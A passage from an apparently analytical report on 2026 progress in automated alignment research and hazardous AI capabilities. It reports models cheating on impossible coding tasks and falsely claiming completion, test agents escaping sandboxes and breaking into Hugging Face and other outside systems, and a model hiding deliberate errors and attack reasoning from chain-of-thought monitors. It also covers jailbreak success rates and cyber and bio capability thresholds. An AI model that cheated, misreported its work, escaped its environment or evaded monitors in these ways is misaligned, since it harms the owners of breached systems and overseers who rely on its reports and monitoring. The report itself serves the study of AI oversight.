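Other evidence counts against the claim. In the trial on Sonnet 4, the evaluation successfully showed that the method didn't work, but Anthropic still lacked a method that suited the new model. Experiments may also become slow again. An agent that gets a result every half hour can try 96 methods in two days, but it can try only one if the failure appears only after a model has worked for two days. Chen and colleagues expect this to be a problem for more serious failures, and worry that alignment will then improve more slowly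 than capabilities. Good evaluations would not remove that delay, but Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

For failures that people already understand, then, the claim looks mostly right. It is less encouraging for the rest of alignment research, because designing an evaluation for a new failure requires working out what the failure is and what would count as evidence of it. This is often the conceptual work that AI was supposed to help with. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work on if a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists. They propose an AI that predicts a model's failures from those of earlier models, and another that turns a few examples of a failure into a test. If agents also design the tests, people again have to judge work in which, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, they may not notice the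 errors.

### What the same agents could do elsewhere

The same agents would be doing capabilities research if a developer replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming ability. Some details would have to change, since capabilities experiments usually need more than half an hour on one processor. But the results give no reason to think that agents could do scored alignment research before scored capabilities research, and they fit Leike's expectation that the two would arrive together.

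The results on jailbreaks are the most relevant to misuse, because a model that resists jailbreaks is harder for an attacker to use. These results help only while the developer controls the model. Someone with their own copy of an open model could have agents work on the same benchmarks with the scoring reversed, to look for the training that makes the model most willing to help with harmful requests.

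The results on deception and power seeking are relevant to escape from human control, but they come from models that had little awareness of being tested. In both week-long runs, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more likely to show that it recognised the audit. Both models started at or very near the lowest possible score on this measure, so the check had little to detect. The check also relied on what the models wrote, and Mythos Preview rarely mentioned the awareness that Anthropic's probes detected. Agents could train such a model to stop only the deception that an audit can detect, and a check based only on the model's words would usually miss the rest.

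## What AI achieves in research that needs judgment

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people chose the problem and designed the scoring method before the agents started work. Researchers often start with neither, so they have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach. It may take months to find out whether they decided well.

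Some developers have tested AI on research that needs judgment by submitting its papers to peer review. Sakana's AI Scientist got a paper into a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Intology reported that its Zochi system got one into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains why these successes are weak evidence. When two committees at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one in.

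### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, with no hints about which approaches were promising. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

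They did this twice. One question, partly from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can take on and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other, from a group that included researchers at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ in kind from the data a model learned from.

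Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and full web access. It could start other agents, called subagents, and have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper and by three outside AI reviewing tools.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, but the agents solved their other technical problems themselves. Beforehand, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

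Both reviewers also thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and noticed that they resembled their own early approaches. One finding by the personas agent interested its reviewer. Betley and colleagues had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful responses can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such responses did not cause this wider misbehavior.

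The reviewers still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and prose so dense that they struggled to tell what the agents had done.

### How the projects went wrong

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on changes in data considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, mostly because of small tests with artificial changes. It had more than a hundred hours left but never went back to them. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed signals don't show that there are no good ones.

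The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, it had some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. It later abandoned its main claim after one early test showed no effect. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas on weak evidence left them with the least interesting ones.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. It noticed, for instance, that the personas agent had picked its examples by hand. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the experiments. The AI reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

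Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. The agents seem to have been quite good at identifying the faults in their papers, but not at judging which ones mattered or deciding what to do about them.

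The study included only two papers, and an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may be why one of them claimed that the task was impossible. Some of the study's designers acknowledge that they had already argued publicly that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to happen soon. These are reasons not to estimate a success rate from the study, but they do little to explain away the faults in the papers, since AI reviewers found many of the same ones.

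### Whether newer models do better

To check whether the failures were peculiar to one model, Kirgis and colleagues gave the data question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's software for agents. Its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending nearly all of it on trying out hypotheses in just over two days, which left little for testing the best one properly. But it found a real dataset with natural changes, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

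More reasoning also helped. In earlier trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote papers on the same two questions that were too poor to send to the reviewers. These are signs of improvement, but only across models released within a few months of each other. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher in this study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

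When asked to use records of the trial runs to improve the software around the agents, Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and didn't address the main problems. The agents themselves had made much the same mistake.

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had already told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

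This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. Interns usually get their questions from somebody else, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions, which is much closer to what the two agents failed to do.

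OpenAI reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure counts supplying a password the same as telling the agent that its whole approach was hopeless. The data also exclude tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably include much of the work that needs the most judgment, so the success rates are little evidence of how well the agents do that work.

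High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This may mean researchers don't trust agents with planning, but plans are also short. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next project may take thousands of lines.

Tests on real research problems are more informative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report published with the model in April 2026, describes a test on 41 bugs from the company's own experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% and was less reliable on the longer problems. Another test used 20 harder problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. For example, the model had to work out why a training run was producing strange measurements. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the three models tested, at 5.8%.

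These problems have definite answers, so the lack of a clear score can't be the only reason that AI struggles with research. Kirgis and colleagues cite another example, in which the research organisation Epoch AI had several leading models play a complex board game 30 times and keep notes on what they learned. The models didn't improve, even though the games had clear results. AI may struggle partly because it learns poorly from a long run of failures, which would slow capabilities research as well as alignment research.

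OpenAI released GPT-5.6 a few months after GPT-5.5. No version of GPT-5.6 reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to its system card. The GPT-5.5 system card equates that threshold with the ability of a good mid-career research engineer.

### When models misreport their work

People can make up for an agent's poor judgment if it accurately reports what it did, but models don't always do so. Bowkis and colleagues cite two tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29%.

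The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and appears in OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.4 lied 7% of the time on the same task and GPT-5.3 Codex 10%, so the newest of the three lied most often. But Apollo found no deceptive actions by GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour. In Anthropic's test, an instruction not to cheat reduced Opus 4.7's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%. The same instruction had much less effect on Opus 4.6, which still cheated 37.5% of the time. So newer models aren't consistently less honest, and developers can reduce the problem.

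These figures don't measure how often models lie about research in general, because the testers chose tasks on which an honest model had to admit failure. But researchers also set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it, and they need the agent to tell them when an experiment can't work. Bowkis and colleagues also cite an April 2026 post in which Greenblatt describes models overselling unfinished work, which is harder to spot than an outright lie.

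The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers more convincing. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every result. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, but the agent in charge, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. One reason for the difference may be that an agent with a negative result can still write a whole paper about it, while an agent whose program doesn't work has failed.

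But an honest negative result can also mislead. Suppose a model reveals a hidden objective in one conversation out of 200, and an agent reads 50 conversations to look for it. The chance that it finds nothing is:

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The agent could truthfully report that it found no sign of a hidden objective. If it then concluded that there wasn't one, it would be making the mistake Nguyen objected to. Giving up too early leads to a dull paper in most fields, but in alignment research a negative result is often reassuring, and a developer might release a model because of it.

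### Whether skill carries over from work that people can check

Models can do highly original work when somebody can check it, so they don't lack insight in general. Opus 4.8, which wrote both rejected papers, scored 96.7% on the 2026 US Mathematical Olympiad, according to Anthropic. The competition took place after the model's training data ended. The previous model scored 69.3%. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

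Some people expect AI's skill at checkable tasks to generalise to other kinds of work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in a February 2026 interview that this will happen if developers keep training models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks. If he is right, AI's weakness in judgment is temporary, and alignment research may not need special training methods.

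Bowkis and colleagues, who cite the interview, are not convinced. They think models improved at writing, for example, by training on similar tasks with feedback from people or from the models' own critiques, not by practicing on tasks with checkable answers. Where human feedback is systematically wrong, nothing would produce the same improvement.

The shadow evaluations fit both explanations. The agents' opening hypotheses were good, perhaps partly because of training on checkable tasks. Their judgment about evidence lagged far behind their engineering, so any transfer was incomplete, but it might still be enough if models continue to improve quickly at checkable tasks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train a model further on checkable tasks, without more feedback on fuzzy ones, and see whether its judgment improved.

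The weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found may also disappear without any such transfer. Open-ended machine-learning research is fuzzy, but it isn't especially hard to supervise. The reviewers had already worked on the questions, were confident in their verdicts, and could point to specific errors. A developer could collect thousands of expert judgments like these and train a model on them. This would be expensive, but it wouldn't require people to judge anything they don't understand.

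AI reviewers could make evaluating research cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues note that if AI could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as a training reward and might make rapid progress. The AI reviewers in their study rejected papers that deserved rejection, which is promising. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviewers would also need to recognise good papers, and to keep doing so after agents had been trained on their judgments. One of the outside tools already recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

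Training of this kind would help most with questions that experts can eventually settle. It would help less with deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe, because the experts may share mistaken assumptions. An agent could therefore become good at writing NeurIPS papers but still be unreliable at the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.

They suggest a test that comes closer to those judgments. Researchers could give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from the middle of a finished project, let it continue, and compare its choices with the human team's. A shadow evaluation grades the final paper, but this would also test the decisions along the way. The test still needs projects with known outcomes, so it can't directly test an agent's judgment about a system more capable than any people have studied.

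### Whether variety can replace taste

Research taste is the ability to tell in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues question whether automated research needs it. They suggest that if good taste just means picking directions that turn out well, agents might do equally well by trying a varied enough set of directions. In their weak-to-strong problem, estimating the probability that each of the teacher's labels is correct is an elegant idea, but in practice it may do worse than a simple method in which the student learns from its own answers.

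Their experience supports this to some extent. In one trial, they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas beforehand. Many sounded well founded but didn't work, and agents that started from the pool made much less progress than those that developed their ideas as they worked. When nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, it makes sense to test many.

But variety can replace taste only if there is another way to pick the best ideas. Wen and colleagues had a score for this. The agents in the shadow evaluations also started with several different ideas, but they discarded the best ones because their tests were poor, so more ideas would not have helped. Wen and colleagues' agents also showed little variety unless people gave them different starting points.

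Automated research might eventually help train research taste. People usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed, so models have little written material from which to learn the difference. Agents record every failure, and Wen and colleagues suggest using these records to train future agents. For now, though, most of the records would come from problems with a score, and taste learned on those may not carry over to problems without one.

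### Turning a vague worry into a question

In the shadow evaluations, the original authors wrote the research question, which may have been the hardest part. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is formalisation, or turning a vague concern into a precise, answerable question. David Africa works at the UK AI Security Institute and reviewed the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues.

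Many researchers worry that a model might behave well in training in order to misbehave later. To test for this, researchers have to define the behavior precisely enough to write an evaluation, and have good reason to think the evaluation measures what they were worried about. Personas are similarly hard to define. A researcher could treat a persona as a cluster in the model's internal activity, a hidden variable that influences its answers, or a state it tends to fall back into. Each definition leads to different experiments, and a well-designed experiment based on the wrong definition may be useless.

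Africa thinks that AI can help by suggesting, say, twenty ways to formalise a concern, but that people still have to recognise which one captures it. He expects this help to make the work perhaps twice as fast, with no great leap before about September 2027. He expects wider judgments, such as which threats deserve the field's attention, to be the last thing AI automates. By contrast, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026.

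The evidence for the forecast about formalisation is weak. Africa himself calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark. He relies largely on what researchers say about their own work, including the leaders of three out of five research agendas, who say they haven't found the right precise questions. This shows that people find formalisation hard, but the unevenness of AI skills suggests that it might not be hard for AI.

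Another of his forecasts already looks doubtful. He estimated that AI would take 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-defined mathematics than practical machine-learning work. He based this partly on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest problems take experts about a week. When he wrote, the best model had solved 37.5% of those problems, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Newer models have solved nearly all of them. Formalisation is a different skill, but 18 months is a long time to expect AI to remain unable to do something.

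Africa also explains how he could be wrong. Taste might be mostly a search through possibilities, which people do by intuition and a machine could do explicitly. New ways of checking claims about alignment could also make formalisation easier to automate. If a tool could quickly work out what each of the twenty formalisations predicts, researchers could reject many of them by experiment.

People might also need less of this judgment than he expects. He mentions Carlsmith's view that developers may be able to support a safety claim with several independent lines of evidence, each of which people can check. If that works, agents could do most of the job by gathering such evidence. But someone would have to establish that the lines of evidence are independent, which Bowkis and colleagues think is one of the hardest judgments in the process.

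How much AI's poor judgment delays alignment research relative to capabilities research depends on how far companies can get by improving known metrics. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research. If much of it does, poor judgment will hold back both fields. If little of it does, agents like those of 2026 could already speed up capabilities research a good deal while alignment researchers are still working out what to measure. Misuse and escape depend even less on this kind of judgment, because an attacker quickly finds out whether a network break-in worked.

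## Which hazardous abilities have already appeared

By November 2026, AI systems could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks without human help. The evidence is more mixed on whether they could help create biological weapons, speed up capabilities research or escape human control.

The evidence of hazardous abilities includes tests of what models can do, developers' decisions to treat a model as dangerous, and a few cases in which AI has caused harm. A cautious developer may classify a model as dangerous before it is, and an ability may exist for a long time before anyone uses it to do damage.

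### Breaking into computer systems

OpenAI rates hazardous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. A model has "High" cyber capability if it removes obstacles to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out.

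The model passed all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, which GPT-5.2-Codex had not done because it wasn't consistent enough. But on the consistency test, which involves breaking into web applications, the new model succeeded 90% of the time and the old one 87%. There were 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts in 102. OpenAI also says that passing all three tests isn't enough to establish High capability, partly because the tests lack the defences of a real target. February 2026 therefore marks a cautious decision, and the ability itself may have arrived somewhat earlier or later.

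Stronger evidence came in April from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours for the whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

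This network was easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company could now build a model with this ability.

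### The first Critical model

A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.

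Test results also support this decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company's security experts gave Astra a goal and the source code of a widely used browser, then watched without offering any ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and took full control within 12 hours.

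Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that Astra can defeat many good defences but perhaps not the best.

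Astra got 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in one browser component, but OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of them from training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one in the same software and used that instead. OpenAI then tested it on flaws that became public after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

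Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Memory could again explain part of this, but it is less likely to explain what happened in Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser. Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 there, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla was looking for bugs to fix, so this is also evidence of how much the same skill can help defenders.

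### Who can use these skills

Developers sometimes restrict public access to a model's dangerous skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of the company's strongest model. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations can apply for access to it. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. In the November versions, Fable blocks requests to write attack code or test a network by breaking into it, and an older model answers instead. OpenAI likewise planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers at first.

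These restrictions are not perfect. On a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If ten such attempts on Astra were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

That figure is for the model alone. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to block harmful requests, and an attacker would usually need more than one useful answer.

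Restrictions on the newest models also don't limit what already public models can do. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, gave people chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, using Claude Code, a public tool that lets Claude act as an agent. Their prompts were simple and contained no real cyber knowledge. The agents, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total.

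The targets were passive, as in AISI's simulation, and the researchers typed the prompts themselves instead of recruiting novices. But a study that found little danger was out of date within a year, because the models had improved and people no longer had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves.

### Biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It has applied this rating to the GPT-5 models and to Astra as a precaution. A model is rated Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering on its own.

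Astra's scores are uneven even within biology. On difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 55.8%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. On questions about fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, it scored 41.4%, below the 54% needed to place in roughly the top fifth of the experts who took the test. Astra refused some of these questions, but counting every refusal as correct would raise its score only to 45.4%.

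It also fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical, in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments. The thresholds are rough, and OpenAI says they were difficult to set. But on one test of protein design, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, even though Astra was much better at hacking. A large gain in one dangerous skill therefore need not bring a large gain in another.

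Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and one called CB-2 for help with new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and in September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR describes a CB-2 model as one that replaces the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a new weapon.

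The decision is getting harder to make. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was a much less clear case than earlier models, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A model that falls below a threshold in September might therefore have met the one that applied in June.

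For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of experts up to 16 hours to work on a task with the model's help. One task involved viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of its 16 participants said they couldn't have completed it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what score would change its mind.

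Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers barely related to the problem. It was also bad at telling which technical details mattered. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made similar mistakes in machine-learning research. The same weak judgment may limit models' ability both to do independent research and to help with new weapons.

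There is less evidence about what people can do in a laboratory with AI help. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues with 153 novices, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to the main outcome. RAND's null result for 2025 chatbots soon went out of date, which is a reason not to rely too much on this one. But an agent can take over the typing in a hacking challenge much more easily than the handling of cells and chemicals.

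In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that people with relevant training are using AI for potentially dangerous work, but it doesn't show that Claude let them do anything they couldn't already do.

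### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to measure than weapon design because an experimenter can see whether people change their minds or donate money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This skill could help people commit fraud or manipulate public opinion, and it could help an AI gain more trust from its overseers than it should have. The second use is harder, because overseers may know that the AI could be manipulating them and can ask colleagues before acting. The results are therefore good evidence that AI has a hazardous ability people could misuse, but weaker evidence that AI could escape human control through persuasion.

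### Faster capabilities research

OpenAI judged that Astra had not reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement. But Astra scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, whereas GPT-5.5 had scored 50.5% on a test of this kind in April. Six of the 41 tasks required the model to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments. These six are alignment research, and they require many of the same skills as the other 35. OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for them.

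Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. The company had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its AI research. In November, thezvi reported a new METR estimate that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

METR's estimate was for an internal model newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. He disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for accelerating research. He seems right that the company can't be confident about this, since the estimate was 1.9 and the true figure could be well below two or as high as three. But the estimate doesn't show that AI systems are improving twice as fast, because experiments still need computing power and time to run.

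Better models can also be harder to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that estimates of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider the result meaningful.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three earlier cases in which Claude had reached the real systems of outside organisations. Two of those organisations had never noticed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

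These incidents did real harm, though far less than a catastrophe, and no human attacker was behind them. They show that agents could get past the barriers around them and would sometimes do so without permission. But METR thought that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, which is closer to reward hacking than to an attempt to escape. To stay free, an AI would also need computers to run on and would have to keep people from finding it and shutting it down.

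Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer who reviewed only 3,000 runs would have a 94% chance of finding none. Most of the runs probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach a real system, so the rate could be much higher among the runs that did.

Newer models have behaved better in tests of this kind. OpenAI built a simulation, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, most of which were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

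Over the same period, models became better at escaping. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 pieces of software like those in its internal systems, including some that isolate running programs. Astra broke through 10, while Sol broke through only one. OpenAI has further layers of security behind such software, but safety now depends more on the model not trying to escape.

Evidence about models' goals is also becoming harder to interpret. The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a suspected test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a set of questions and hide this, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. AISI also found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems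 than Sol without writing out any reasoning.

Astra was following instructions when it hid those errors, and it didn't hide them when OpenAI only told it about the monitor. But when OpenAI told Astra to attack the infrastructure in its simulation, Astra wrote much less reasoning if it knew that a monitor was reading it. The monitor then caught far fewer of the attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to avoid being caught. Astra couldn't do complex mathematics in secret while working on a coding task, however, and a monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack in the simulation. Sandbagging leaves fewer traces, and OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch it reliably, which is a serious problem for Carlsmith's plan for using possible schemers.

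### How the dates compare

The table lists the main events alongside Anthropic's two experiments with automated alignment researchers. It dates those experiments by the release of the model that did most of the work, because the ability existed by then at the latest. The other dates are for the test, decision or incident itself, so some of those abilities may have existed earlier.

| Date (2026) | Event | Kind of evidence | What it bears on |
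|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex becomes the first model rated High for cyber | Precautionary classification | Misuse |
| February | Release of Claude Opus 4.6, which reached a PGR of 0.97 in the experiment by Wen and colleagues | Measured ability | Scored alignment research |
| April | Public AI agents solve hacking challenges that had defeated novices with 2025 chatbots | Measured ability | Misuse |
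| April | Mythos Preview completes a 32-step simulated attack | Measured ability | Misuse and escape |
| May | Release of Claude Opus 4.8, which reduced ten known failures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues | Measured ability | Scored alignment research |
| June | AI proves more persuasive than human experts | Measured ability | Misuse and escape |
| July | Test agents break into Hugging Face | Harm that occurred | Escape |
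| September | Astra becomes the first model rated Critical for cyber | Classification supported by tests | Misuse and escape |
| September | Mythos 5.1 counts as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Developer's classification | Misuse |
| November | METR estimates a speed-up of about 1.9 times in AI research at Anthropic | Outside estimate | Acceleration |

AI models developed dangerous cyber skills and the ability to do alignment research on scored tasks within months of each other, so there was hardly any period when they could do the useful work but not the dangerous work. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example. It did very well on the weak-to-strong problem, and it also solved RAND's hacking challenges and got halfway through AISI's simulated attack.

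No model has yet been shown to help with novel weapons at the CB-2 level or to do independent conceptual research. Opus 4.8 did well on the ten known failures, but it also wrote the two papers that reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If poor judgment is holding back both abilities, fixing that could make a model much better at alignment research and weapons design at about the same time.

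## What task horizons by domain say about the order

Time horizons might show how close AI is to the abilities it still lacks, which a dated list of abilities can't do. If researchers knew AI's horizon in hacking, capabilities research and alignment research, how fast each was growing, and how long a task each threshold required, they could calculate which threshold AI would cross first. They have fairly good numbers for software, rougher ones for hacking, and almost none for alignment research.

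### From success rates to horizons

METR uses a logistic curve to relate a model's chance of success to the length of a task:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^b. On software tasks, *b* averages roughly 0.6 according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, so e^b is about 1.8.

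The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so:

log₂(h ÷ t) = ln 4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.31

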